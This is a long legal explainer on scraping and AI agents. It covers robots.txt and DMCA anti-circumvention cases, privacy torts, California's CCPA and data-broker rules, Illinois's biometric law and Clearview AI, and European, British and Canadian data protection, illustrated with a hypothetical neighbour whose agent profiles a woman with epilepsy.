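Allow: /forum/welcome
```

The first line names the program the rules apply to, OpenAI's training crawler. The second is a request not to fetch any address on the site that begins with "/forum/". The third makes an exception for the welcome page, which works because the longer matching rule takes precedence. Other programs may fetch everything, since the file contains no rules for them. To address every program, an owner can replace the name with an asterisk.

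A robots.txt file does not block access. The web server will send a forum's pages to any program that requests them, whether or not the program has read the rules. The user-agent string is no safeguard either, because each program supplies its own and can supply a false one. According to the 2022 robots.txt standard, the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, Mashable and more than 40 other titles, tried to give robots.txt legal force. It alleged that GPTBot had copied its articles even though the publisher had used robots.txt to disallow the crawler. It relied on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Congress wrote the 1998 law with pirated DVDs, e-books and software in mind.

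Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, dismissed this claim in December 2025 in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. Stein (2025) reasoned that robots.txt controls access to a website no more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn. A crawler can continue without a password or any other process, so ignoring the file is not like breaking a lock. Ziff Davis pointed to a 2007 decision that had treated robots.txt as an access control. Stein answered that the file in that case had blocked people from viewing archived pages, because the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine acted on it.

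Stein's decision concerned only this part of copyright law, and Ziff Davis's main infringement claims continued. An operator can also become legally bound by robots.txt by promising to follow it. Reddit alleges that Anthropic publicly claimed to honour robots.txt while ignoring it on Reddit, and Loeb & Loeb report that Thompson counted this allegation toward the unfair competition claim. A website can also make following robots.txt a condition of its terms of service. For years, Twitter's terms allowed crawling that followed its robots.txt and prohibited scraping without consent.

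The European Union gives such signals more weight. Its copyright law lets companies mine publicly available text and data unless the rights holder has objected, and for online material the objection should be machine-readable. Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having their crawlers follow robots.txt. These rules protect copyright owners, so they do not settle whether a company may collect facts about the people a page describes.

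### Technical barriers

Site owners have more success when they install something that turns programs away. In January 2025 Google introduced SearchGuard, which detects automated requests for search results and refuses them. Google sued SerpApi under section 1201 that December, alleging that it got past SearchGuard by making its requests look human. Damages can range from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention.

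Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in California, dismissed the case on 20 July 2026. The trade publication PPC Land reports that she found two flaws in Google's complaint. First, many results pages contain nothing that Google claimed was copyrighted, and the law does not cover barriers around uncopyrighted material. Second, some pages display a licensed image in a box called a Knowledge Panel, but Google had not shown that the image's owner authorized SearchGuard to protect it. She did accept that Google had adequately alleged circumvention and that people other than copyright owners may sue.

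*Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google amended its complaint and the judge dismissed it again in November, giving Google until 30 November to try once more. She did not rule that SerpApi's scraping was lawful.

On 31 July, Engelmayer reached a different result over the same barrier, allowing most of Reddit's section 1201 claims to proceed. Reddit alleged that Perplexity used SerpApi's tool to collect Reddit posts from Google's search results for its answer engine. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* explains that Reddit succeeded where Google had failed because Reddit described its agreements in enough detail to show that it had authorized Google to guard its content, while Google had said little more than that it held licences.

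The defendants argued that SearchGuard cannot control access to pages that any person can read. Engelmayer compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens a house only to its residents. Such a lock still controls access even though it lets some people in. By this reasoning, a page that is public to people can still be closed to software.

Under the CFAA, by contrast, a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from programs) does not make an open page private, in Chen's view. Following Kerr, he reasoned that it slows visitors down but, unlike a password, does not limit entry to particular people. Software that gets past a CAPTCHA may therefore be lawful under the CFAA and still violate section 1201, if the page holds copyrighted work and the copyright owner has authorized the barrier. ZwillGen asks whether the DMCA has become the CFAA "by another name".

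It is unclear how this applies to user-directed agents. Engelmayer thought Reddit had plausibly accused Perplexity itself of circumvention, because Perplexity set the parameters and ran the queries. An agent that meets a CAPTCHA while shopping for its user in the user's own browser might get the more generous treatment that Perplexity received from the Ninth Circuit, but that ruling concerned a different statute. Both SerpApi rulings came before anyone had to prove the alleged facts.

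Section 1201 might, in theory, help the woman on the epilepsy forum. She owns the copyright in her post, if the writing is original enough, and the statute lets "any person injured" by a violation sue. Engelmayer also gave weight to Reddit's deletion feature, which he thought helps people speak candidly about subjects such as addiction and mental health, and which scraped copies defeat. But copyright protects her words, not the fact that she had a seizure in March, so someone who collected only that fact from an unguarded page would not infringe her copyright.

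### How much traffic is too much

Trespass to chattels limits the burden that a visitor may place on a server, regardless of what data the visitor collects. The eBay case from 2000 is still the most useful one for server owners. The judge stopped Bidder's Edge from crawling eBay's site even though its crawler used only a small share of eBay's capacity. He reasoned that if he allowed one crawler, others would follow, and together they might keep out eBay's customers.

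*Intel v. Hamidi* narrowed this claim three years later. Intel complained that its staff lost time reading and discussing Ken Hamidi's mass emails. California's supreme court held, by four votes to three, that an owner must show actual or threatened harm to the computers themselves, so the lost staff time did not count. The court could still accept the eBay decision because the judge in that case had feared that the system would be overloaded.

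Modern scraping claims often fail on this point. In X's case against Bright Data, Judge Alsup rejected the trespass claim because X had not plausibly described any impairment of its servers. Reddit has alleged that Anthropic's scraping reduced its server capacity, which is the kind of harm that *Hamidi* requires. The eBay judge worried that other crawlers would follow the first, and that concern could also apply to a popular agent's many small errands. This law does not protect the people whose posts an agent copies, because an agent can read a forum slowly for a year without burdening the server.

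### Newer signals, and fetches that a user triggers

Most scrapers obeyed robots.txt before 2024 and still do, according to Pattison and colleagues, but some early AI agents ignored it and disguised themselves. Site owners also wanted more control than robots.txt was built to give. They can use the file to ask a program to stay away from a page, but they can't use it to state a general rule that welcomes search engines and objects to AI training, so they have to list each company's training crawler by name and keep the list up to date.

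In 2025 the IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences to fill this gap. Its early drafts define a short vocabulary for stating preferences about uses such as AI training, which a site's owner can put in robots.txt or send with each page. These preferences would also be requests, and the owner could hardly observe whether they were followed, because they concern what happens to a page after someone has fetched it.

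A second IETF effort, Web Bot Auth, deals with false labels. An agent's operator signs each request with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which the website uses to check that the request came from that operator. ChatGPT's cloud browser already signs its requests, but an agent that does not sign remains as hard to identify as before.

A signature gives a website a reliable basis for deciding how to treat an agent, though it does not oblige the site to admit the agent or the agent to obey the site. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, has built a programme that lets owners charge crawlers for entry. If a site refuses every program without a valid signature, a scraper that gets in by pretending to be human has bypassed a barrier, which is more than ignoring a posted request. Judges might then see the barrier as Engelmayer saw SearchGuard, though the owner would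 still have to show that it protects copyrighted work.

Operators disagree about whether robots.txt covers a page that a user has asked for. OpenAI says the file may not apply to such requests. In their 2025 guidance to website owners, Google and Perplexity wrote that they generally ignore it when a user triggers the fetch. Anthropic, by contrast, let site owners use robots.txt to refuse visits that Claude makes at a user's request.

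An agent that opens a link for a user does much the same thing as a browser, which does not consult robots.txt. But a single request can also set off hundreds of fetches of pages that the user never named. Koster's 1994 proposal offers a better test than who started the task, because it defines robots as programs that traverse many pages by following links from one to the next. By this definition, an agent that opens the single epilepsy thread its user pasted into the chat is not a robot, but an agent that works through four hundred threads to "find out what people there say about their seizures" is one, even though a person asked for the result.

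## What can Americans do about the collection of information anyone can see?

Laws on logins, terms of service and robots.txt mostly give claims to website owners. American law gives the people described on a page few claims of their own against whoever collects the information. Judges have usually held that what is open to view is not private, and most state privacy statutes exempt publicly available information. The strongest protection comes from laws that regulate what companies make from public material, such as face scans made from photographs.

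### The privacy torts

A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue. Two privacy torts matter most for online collection. One is intrusion upon seclusion, which someone commits by intentionally intruding into a private place, conversation or matter in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The victim can sue even if the intruder never publishes anything.

The other tort is public disclosure of private facts. The California Court of Appeal explained in *Moreno v. Hanford Sentinel* (2009) that a claim succeeds only if the defendant publicly disclosed a private fact, the disclosure is offensive to a reasonable person, and the public has no legitimate interest in the fact.

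Cynthia Moreno, a university student, posted a scathing "Ode" to her home town, Coalinga, on MySpace. She removed it six days later, but the principal of the local high school had already passed it to the newspaper, which printed it with her full name. Her family received death threats, and her father closed his business. The court rejected the privacy claim because anyone could have opened the page. In a passage quoted by the California Employment Law Report, the judges added that it made no difference that Moreno had expected a limited audience. But they let her family pursue a separate claim that the principal had deliberately caused them emotional distress.

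The same judges accepted that "private is not equivalent to secret" and that a fact can stay private after a few people learn it. So the woman with epilepsy would have a better claim if a newspaper took the news of her seizure from a closed group of patients rather than from the open forum.

### When watching in public goes too far

The best-known exception comes from a dispute between General Motors and Ralph Nader, who had criticised the safety of its cars. Nader alleged that the company's agents had questioned his acquaintances about his politics and sex life, sent women to proposition him, tapped his phone and followed him in public. New York's highest court had to decide which of these allegations could count as an invasion of privacy under the law of Washington, DC.

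Chief Judge Fuld (1970), in *Nader v. General Motors Corp*, accepted the wiretapping claim but rejected the claim about interviews with Nader's acquaintances, because Nader had already told them whatever they knew. Observing someone in a public place was not an invasion of privacy either. However, surveillance could be so "overzealous" that the victim could sue, as Casebriefs' *Nader v. General Motors Corp* summarises. In Fuld's example, anyone may see a customer enter a bank, but a person who gets close enough to read the value of the notes the customer withdraws has gone too far.

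Judge Charles Breitel, in a separate opinion in Cetient's *Nader v. General Motors Corp*, reasoned that systematic surveillance in public might itself invade a person's privacy by exhaustively recording acts that nobody would otherwise connect. This fits an AI agent better than Fuld's example does. An agent that reads 12 years of a stranger's open posts gets no closer to any one post than other readers do, but it connects them all. Breitel's opinion was not the court's, and General Motors settled the case, so no jury decided where overzealous surveillance began.

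Federal judges in California have recently let similar arguments about online tracking proceed. Christina Riganian and Donna Spurgeon sued LiveRamp, a data broker they had never dealt with. They alleged that it had compiled their online and offline activities into "identity profiles" for sale, according to the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* on Justia. Their complaint also referred to "cradle-to-grave profiles", according to MediaPost's *LiveRamp Must Face Privacy Claims, Judge Rules*. In July 2025, Judge Jon Tigar refused to dismiss most of the case, including the intrusion claim.

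Other companies have had similar trouble. Bloomberg Law's *Experian Loses Bid to Dismiss Suit Over Tapad Online Tracker* (2026) reports that an intrusion claim survived against Experian, which allegedly followed people across websites such as Zillow and Buzzfeed. OpenX, an advertising company, argued that its tracker identified only devices, but the National Law Review reports that a judge was unpersuaded because the plaintiffs alleged that OpenX linked those devices to profiles of individuals. However, in *Dellasala v. Samba TV, Inc* (2025), a judge in the Northern District of California dismissed an intrusion claim by three people from other states, though she let them try again.

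All these rulings came before trial, in cases about browsing histories, which other people cannot normally see. The woman who posted on the open forum would have to persuade a judge to extend the reasoning to material she had published herself. She could use Breitel's argument and say that the profile reveals things about her that no single post does.

### What counts as "publicly available"

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives the state's residents rights over personal information that businesses hold, including rights to see it, delete it and stop its sale. Residents can also limit how a business uses sensitive information, such as details of their health, sexual orientation or immigration status. None of these rights applies to "publicly available" information, even if it is sensitive. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 435* (2026),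 the term covers:

- information "lawfully made available" from government records;
- details that a business "has a reasonable basis to believe" the person concerned or widely distributed media lawfully made public;
- information that a person has disclosed to someone else, who then makes it available, unless the person had "restricted the information to a specific audience".

The original 2018 law exempted only government records, and only for uses compatible with the government's purpose in publishing them. The legislature removed the compatibility requirement in 2019. Voters added the other two categories in 2020 through Proposition 24, which strengthened the CCPA in other ways. Other states also have such an exemption, and Virginia's wording is close to California's.

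The CCPA does not protect the name and job that a company copies from a woman's public social media profile, because the company can reasonably believe that she made them public. It does not protect her photograph either, but it does protect a face template that the company extracts from the photograph without her knowledge, because the law's definition of publicly available information excludes biometric information collected that way.

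A post limited to friends is protected because its author restricted the audience. It should stay protected if a friend copies it to an open page, though a company that finds the copy may argue that it reasonably thought the author had published it. But if the woman tells her running club about her epilepsy without asking it to keep this private, and the club passes it on, the information may count as publicly available even though she never posted it anywhere. Few people tell every club, shop and app they deal with not to pass on what they learn. Consumer Reports, in a letter that the committee quotes, warned that the category of publicly available information could "swallow the whole of CCPA".

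Hackers who put a hospital's patient files online have not made them available lawfully. A company that downloads the files from a hacking forum could hardly claim it reasonably believed otherwise. That defence becomes more plausible as the data spreads, because a diagnosis copied from site to site may no longer show that it came from the hospital.

It is less clear how the law treats inferences drawn from public information. A company might read a woman's public posts about giving up driving and a new prescription, and conclude that she has epilepsy. The CCPA's definition of personal information, reproduced in the California Legislature's *SB 435* (2026), includes inferences used to build a profile of a person's characteristics or behaviour. *A Mini-Guide to Making Sense of Personal Information* (2026), from the state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, gives the example of a prediction that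 someone is about to marry or change jobs. California's attorney general took the view in 2022 that an inference counts as personal information even when the business drew it from public sources. On that reading, the posts are exempt but the company's conclusion is not, so the woman could ask to see it. Businesses can still dispute this because the attorney general's opinions do not bind judges.

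SB 435 would have narrowed the exemption in 2026 by deleting the category for information that passes through someone else and removing the words "has a reasonable basis to believe". Business associations objected that companies would become liable for facts they could not know, such as a government office having released a record by mistake. They also said a speaker list for a public event could lose its exemption because the speakers had given their details to the organiser.

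The associations also relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the US Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. The committee replied in its analysis that the law in *Sorrell* had singled out drug marketers while letting others use the same data, and that SB 435 would not single out a group in this way. The distinction is fair but does not settle how far a state may restrict the use of truthful public information. An Assembly committee held the bill back on 13 August 2026, so the 2020 wording stands.

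### Clearview AI and the Illinois biometric law

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) requires a private company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry, a fingerprint or a voiceprint. The Act does not exempt scans made from public material. Victims can sue, and may receive $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

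Clearview AI built what it calls "a search engine for faces" by using software to scrape photographs from public websites, including social media, news sites and the payment app Venmo. According to the National Law Review, the collection contains more than 60 billion images. In *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, Judge Hamilton (2026) of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, described how the system works. It converts each face into a set of numbers that represents its geometry. When a customer uploads a photograph of a stranger, the system returns other photographs of that person with links to the pages where they appeared. Those pages may reveal the person's name, friends, religion or politics.

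Private companies originally used Clearview to identify people in surveillance footage. The department store Macy's was a customer, and the plaintiffs alleged that Clearview had also given access to political allies, including members of Congress. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued in an Illinois court in 2020, after *The New York Times* exposed the business.

Clearview argued that the photographs were already public and that the First Amendment protected collecting and analysing them as speech, much like running a search engine. Judge Pamela Meyerson, the trial judge in the ACLU's case, rejected this argument in 2021. She accepted that making faceprints involves some protected activity, because people need information to speak. But BIPA restricted only the extraction of faceprints without consent, so Clearview could still collect and display the photographs. She therefore applied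 a moderately strict test and found that the state had a strong enough interest in letting people control their biometrics.

Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman, who handled the federal class actions, also rejected a First Amendment argument for dismissing the BIPA claims. No appeals court ruled on this defence in either case. The defence remains the most serious threat to laws like BIPA, because the Supreme Court could read *Sorrell* more broadly than these judges did.

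The ACLU's case ended in a May 2022 settlement that permanently banned Clearview from giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with BIPA, and required it to let Illinois residents opt out. By the time of Hamilton's opinion, Clearview's only customers were government agencies and their contractors, so the settlement did much less to limit police use. Regulators in Europe, Britain and Canada have also acted against the company, under laws that do not generally exempt public photographs.

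The federal class actions took longer. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the lawyers negotiated a stake in the company. The class would receive the value of 23% of Clearview if it was sold or listed on a stock exchange, or could take a share of its revenue instead. All eight original class representatives refused to agree, and the lead lawyers replaced them. Judge Coleman approved the deal in March 2025, accepting an estimate that the stake was worth about $51.75 million.

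The Seventh Circuit vacated that approval on 13 July 2026. Each class member from Illinois would have received ten shares of the settlement, each from California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. Nobody in the negotiations represented only the people who would get one share. Judge Hamilton did not object to the equity stake or to the lack of new limits on Clearview. He sent the case back, and a new settlement may look quite different.

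Hamilton's reasons for not insisting on new limits show how important it is to have a statute like BIPA. He called the nationwide unjust enrichment claim speculative because the plaintiffs alleged only that Clearview had scraped and analysed photographs people had already posted. He also noted that the objectors had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated.

BIPA has also become less costly to violate. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that each scan could be a new violation of the Act. The legislature amended the law in 2024 to limit each victim to one recovery, and Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* explains that federal judges must now apply this limit to older cases too.

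### Deleting a data broker's file

In California, a data broker is a business that knowingly collects and sells the personal information of people with whom it has no direct relationship. Jaworski, in *Is Your Business a Data Broker?*, counts four states that regulate brokers, but only California lets people send one deletion request to all the brokers on its register. The Delete Act created this system, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP).

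Brokers had to start processing deletion requests on 1 August 2026. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), more than 550,000 Californians had signed up by early October, and the platform covered over 650 brokers. At least 100 brokers had deleted data about 70% of these people. LexBlog reports that brokers face a fine of $200 a day for each request they ignore.

The definition covers some companies that may not think of themselves as brokers. CalPrivacy (2026) fined SalesIntel Research for failing to register. According to the agency, one of the company's products identifies anonymous website visitors and supplies their contact details. In August, CalPrivacy also ordered LocateSmarter to pay $116,490, partly because it had required people to provide part of their Social Security numbers to opt out.

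Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in 2026 that strengthen these rights. SB 923 extends the CCPA's right to delete to information that a business acquired from third parties. CalPrivacy's *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights* (2026) explains that the right used to cover only information the business had collected from the person. AB 883 makes brokers check for new requests every 30 days instead of every 45, and gives them ten days to delete information about judges and elected state officials. Newsom vetoed a third bill, which would have banned businesses from selling sensitive personal information, according to Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026).

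None of these deletion rights cover publicly available information. A broker can delete the advertising number of a woman's phone and still keep her property record and a copy of her public forum post. DROP is therefore most useful for removing data that people never published, and it helps little with scraped posts.

### When a private person asks for a profile

Suppose the woman with epilepsy moves house, and her new neighbour asks an AI agent to find out about her. The agent finds the price of her house in public records, her employer on a public profile, and her post on the forum. It concludes that she probably cannot drive at the moment, and writes a two-page report for the neighbour.

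She would struggle to win a privacy tort claim against either of them. The agent read only open pages and gave the result to one man, and public disclosure generally means telling the public at large. If he shared the profile with the whole street, her claim would fail as Moreno's did, because her post was already public. Her best argument might be Breitel's, but a single search looks much less like overzealous surveillance than months of following someone.

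The CCPA covers only for-profit businesses that operate in California and pass one of three thresholds, so it does not apply to the neighbour. A business passes if its annual revenue is above $25 million (a figure that rises with inflation), if it buys, sells or shares the information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or if it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such information.

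The agent's maker may well meet one of the CCPA's thresholds, but the law covers a company only if it also determines, alone or with others, why and how personal information is processed. Here the neighbour decided why, and the company's software largely determined how. The company would look more like a business covered by the law if it kept the profile to train its models. The agent's conclusion about her driving would then probably count as personal information, and she could ask the company for it, though she would first have to learn that the profile existed.

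Selling such profiles could also make the company a data broker. A people-search website that charges for reports on strangers fits California's definition if the reports include information that isn't exempt. An AI company would reply that its subscribers pay for a general tool and that it does not knowingly sell anything about the woman. That defence is reasonable for an ordinary assistant but weak for one advertised as a way to look people up.

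But the neighbour could face a claim in Illinois if he had the agent scan the woman's photograph and match her face with others online, because BIPA covers individuals as well as companies. The Fair Credit Reporting Act could apply if he were a landlord and wanted the profile to help him decide whether to rent to her. This 1970 federal law regulates companies that regularly compile reports for decisions about credit, jobs or housing, even when the facts come from public sources. It requires them to take reasonable steps to make the reports accurate, and lets people dispute errors. In 2012 the people-search company Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle the Federal Trade Commission's charges that it had marketed profiles to recruiters without following the Act.

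## What do European, British and Canadian laws say about public personal data?

In California, the woman with epilepsy has few rights over the forum post that her neighbour's agent found, because she published it herself. By contrast, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, has no general exemption for personal data that anyone can see. Britain kept a nearly identical version when it left the EU. Canadian statutes exempt some "publicly available" information, but judges disagree about whether a social media post qualifies.

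### Published data is still personal data

Finland lets anyone see what people earn and pay in tax. Two Finnish companies collected these figures for about 1.2 million people, printed them in a newspaper and supplied a text-message service that sent out individuals' figures. In *Satamedia* (2008), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that data protection law still applied to the published figures, because exempting all published information would leave the law with little effect. It left the Finnish courts to decide whether the companies were acting solely for journalism, which the law treats more leniently.

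*Google Spain* (2014) explains why collecting public facts can harm someone. In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed two notices about the forced sale of Mario Costeja González's property to pay social security debts. More than ten years later, a Google search for his name still returned them. The newspaper could keep the notices online because it had published them lawfully, but the EU Court of Justice held that Google processed the information separately and could be obliged to remove the links from results for his name. A search on a name gives a structured overview of a person and connects facts that would otherwise be hard to put together. People in public life have a weaker claim to removal.

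Judge Breitel made much the same point in the Nader case. An agent that profiles a stranger goes further than Google did, because it reads the pages it lists and draws conclusions from them.

### A recruiter's agent

Suppose a recruitment firm in Munich asks an agent to find bridge engineers who speak Polish, using only open pages. The firm needs one of the GDPR's six legal bases for collecting their details. Consent rarely works, since the firm has never dealt with these people. Private companies that scrape usually rely on "legitimate interests" instead. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explains how to apply that basis to scraping in the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The draft concerns companies that scrape in order to train AI models, but the test comes from the GDPR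 itself and applies to the recruiter too. It has three parts:

1. The firm must have a legitimate interest, meaning one that is lawful, clearly stated and real. Filling a client's vacancy qualifies. In 2024 the Court of Justice rejected the Dutch regulator's view that a purely commercial interest could not count.
2. The collection must be necessary for that interest, so the firm has to ask whether something less intrusive would work as well. The agent needs names, work histories, languages and business contact details. It does not need holiday photos, or four thousand profiles to find forty candidates.
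3. The engineers' own interests and rights must not override the firm's.

The third part depends heavily on what the engineers could reasonably expect. Someone who fills in an open profile on a professional network expects recruiters to read it. But if the same person writes on a hobby forum about caring for a sick parent, an agent that adds the post to the candidate file would probably tip the balance against the firm.

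The EDPB reasons that people are less likely to expect scraping if they know a site uses robots.txt or CAPTCHAs to keep programs out, though the absence of a robots.txt file does not amount to consent. In American law robots.txt mostly concerns the site's owner, but in Europe it can also strengthen the position of the people whose details are on the page.

A firm that would otherwise fail the balancing test can add safeguards, such as skipping pages that need a login or letting people object before it collects anything. Steps that the GDPR already requires do not count as added safeguards.

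Even if the firm passes, it may not later use the results for a purpose incompatible with filling the vacancy, such as selling the list to an insurer. It must also collect no more than it needs. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. An agent could download the whole list, or it could ask the organiser about that one name and learn nothing about the other guests. The AEPD points out that a human assistant would face the same choice, and that the outcome depends on how the organisation designs the task. It also asks organisations to consider whether an agent's long-term memory needs to hold personal data from past cases. Otherwise, the recruiter's agent might keep data on the rejected engineers for years.

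The firm must also tell the engineers that it has their details, where it got them and why. It must do so within a month, or when it first contacts them if that is sooner. It can skip individual notices if they would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but it must then publish the information. In the EDPB's examples, a developer that scrapes 20 years of social media pages and forums without direct identifiers may publish a notice on its website, but one that collects recent posts from 5,000 members of a closed group, along with their names and email addresses, has to tell each of them. Forty engineers with published work addresses resemble the second group.

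### Health, sexuality and politics

The GDPR generally forbids the use of data about a person's health, sexual orientation, political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", but the Court of Justice has read this exception narrowly.

*Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023) began when Germany's competition authority ordered Meta to stop combining, without users' consent, their Facebook accounts with records of what they did on other websites and apps. The Court held that people do not make anything public merely by visiting a site about a sensitive subject, such as a health condition. If they type something in or click a "like" button there, the exception applies only if they have explicitly chosen, knowing the facts, to show that information to an unlimited number of people, for example through privacy settings.

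*Schrems v. Meta* (2024) concerned the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems, who had said at a public panel discussion that he was gay. The Court accepted that he might have manifestly made this public, but held that the remark did not permit Meta to use other data about his sexual orientation that it had obtained from outside websites and apps. The Court also held that Meta may not use all the personal data it gathers to target advertising without any time limit or distinction between types of data.

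A German judge would therefore ask what the woman with epilepsy understood about the forum. She probably made her seizure public if the forum clearly told members that anyone could read their threads, but probably not if threads were open by default and members reasonably thought only patients were reading. The exception would not apply if her husband had written the post, because she would not have published the information herself. Where the exception does apply, it lifts only the special ban, so a company copying the thread would still need a legal basis. After *Schrems*, the company also could not cite her post as a reason to buy her pharmacy records.

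Inferences can be sensitive too. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the EU Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner can reveal the official's sexual orientation, and that the stricter rules for sensitive data then apply. Similarly, an agent that infers from a woman's posts that she has epilepsy has created health data. California law may entitle her to see that inference, but in the EU the company may need a legal exception before its agent can make it.

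*Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* also sets the rule that is hardest for agents to follow. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. Agents collect whole pages, and a single screenshot of an epilepsy thread can contain health data about 20 people.

### Private people and their agents

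The GDPR does not apply to someone acting "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Its preamble mentions letters, address books and social networking as possible examples. The neighbour who asked an agent about the woman would rely on this exemption.

The Court of Justice first limited the household exemption in *Lindqvist* (2003), under an earlier directive. Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, made web pages at home about herself and 18 colleagues. The pages mentioned that one colleague had hurt her foot and was working half-time. The Court held that the exemption did not cover pages open to an indefinite number of people, and that the information about the foot injury was health data.

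A neighbour who uses an agent to look someone up and keeps the report to himself is probably exempt from data protection law. The Dutch regulator's 2024 guidance called scraping almost always illegal, but allowed a hobby project whose results the scraper shares with only a few friends. The neighbour would lose the exemption if he posted the report in an open group for the street, and a landlord using it to decide whether to let someone a flat would not be exempt at all. The EDPB draws a similar line for smart glasses. According to Europrivacy, wearers take on legal responsibility if they share footage on a public account or use the glasses for professional or political activities.

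The law is less clear if the neighbour has his agent check her posts every morning. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech man whose windows had been broken put up a camera that filmed his own entrance, the footpath and the house opposite. The Court held that this was not a purely household activity because the camera also covered public space, even though he only wanted to protect his family. Checking a neighbour's posts every day is similarly constant and directed outward. In the neighbour's favour, the preamble expressly mentions online activity, and reading a page records less than filming a street. I would not expect a regulator to pursue him over one search, but daily monitoring is much harder to describe as purely personal.

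### Who answers for the agent?

The GDPR places most duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process the data. A "processor" handles data on the controller's instructions. An agent cannot be either, because it is only a means of doing the work. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) takes the position that an agent may carry out the steps alone, but the organisation that deploys it remains responsible for them.

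In the recruiter's case, the firm is therefore the controller and the company that runs the agent is its processor. That company becomes a controller in its own right if it uses the engineers' data for its own purposes, such as retraining its model. The AEPD also warns that an agent might accept a website's request for consent while doing its task and so create legal relationships that nobody intended.

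This division is less clear when the agent chooses its own sources. The EDPB describes a processor as someone who follows documented instructions, particularly about which sources and kinds of data to use. If a firm types "find me bridge engineers", it leaves the choice of sources and data to software that another company designed, and that company may share responsibility. In a 2018 case about Jehovah's Witnesses, the Court of Justice held that the religious community was a joint controller of notes that members took on people they visited at home, because it had organised and encouraged the visits. It did not matter whether the community could see the notes.

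The same reasoning could apply to a company that promotes an agent as a way to look people up, even if its staff never read a report. This matters most when the user is exempt, because the preamble states that the GDPR still applies to those who provide the means for household processing. The woman might therefore have a claim against the agent's provider but none against her neighbour. The provider would answer that it sells a general tool, like a word processor, but a word processor does not select which pages to open or infer from them anything about someone's health. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning in the Perplexity case would not help the provider much either, because it depended on whose computer contacted Amazon, whereas European judges ask who determined the purposes and essential means of the processing.

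Regulators have not yet answered the question for private users, and the AEPD expressly left domestic use out of its guidance.

### Clearview in Europe and Britain

Clearview, which sells searches of a database of scraped faces, has no office in the EU. The French, Italian and Greek regulators each fined it €20 million in 2022. In September 2024 the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million and threatened further penalties of up to €5.1 million if the violations continued. The Dutch regulator found that Clearview had no lawful ground for building its database of face codes, had not properly informed the people in it, and had ignored people's requests to see their data. Clearview called the decision unenforceable because it had neither premises nor customers in the EU. The Dutch regulator said it would look into holding the company's directors personally liable. Vlačihová judges in *60 miliard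 tváří* that this test of Europe's enforcement tools is going badly so far.

In Britain the dispute has been over whether the law applies to Clearview at all. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction, because Clearview's customers were by then foreign police and security agencies and its work for them fell outside the law's scope.

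The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025. The British and EU rules cover a company based abroad if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in their territory. In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), the tribunal held that software that automatically collects, sorts and stores data can be monitoring, even if no person is watching, if someone may later use the data to profile people. It also held that the law reaches a company whose processing relates to monitoring by its customers. An American company whose agents build files on Londoners for its clients could fall within British law on either ground.

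The judges sent the question of whether Clearview had broken the rules back to the first tribunal, and in December they let Clearview appeal on jurisdiction, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal began a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports Clearview's argument that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. Privacy International, a charity supporting the Commissioner, replies that only states can claim state immunity and that a private contractor does not acquire it by working for them, according to Rijo (2026) in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*.

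### Canadian judges disagree about "publicly available"

Canada's private-sector privacy laws generally require consent, with an exception for publicly available information. In February 2021, a joint investigation by four Canadian privacy commissioners found that Clearview AI had violated the law in all four jurisdictions. Scassa's *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation* explains that the commissioners of British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec can issue binding orders, but the federal commissioner cannot. All three issued orders, which Clearview challenged.

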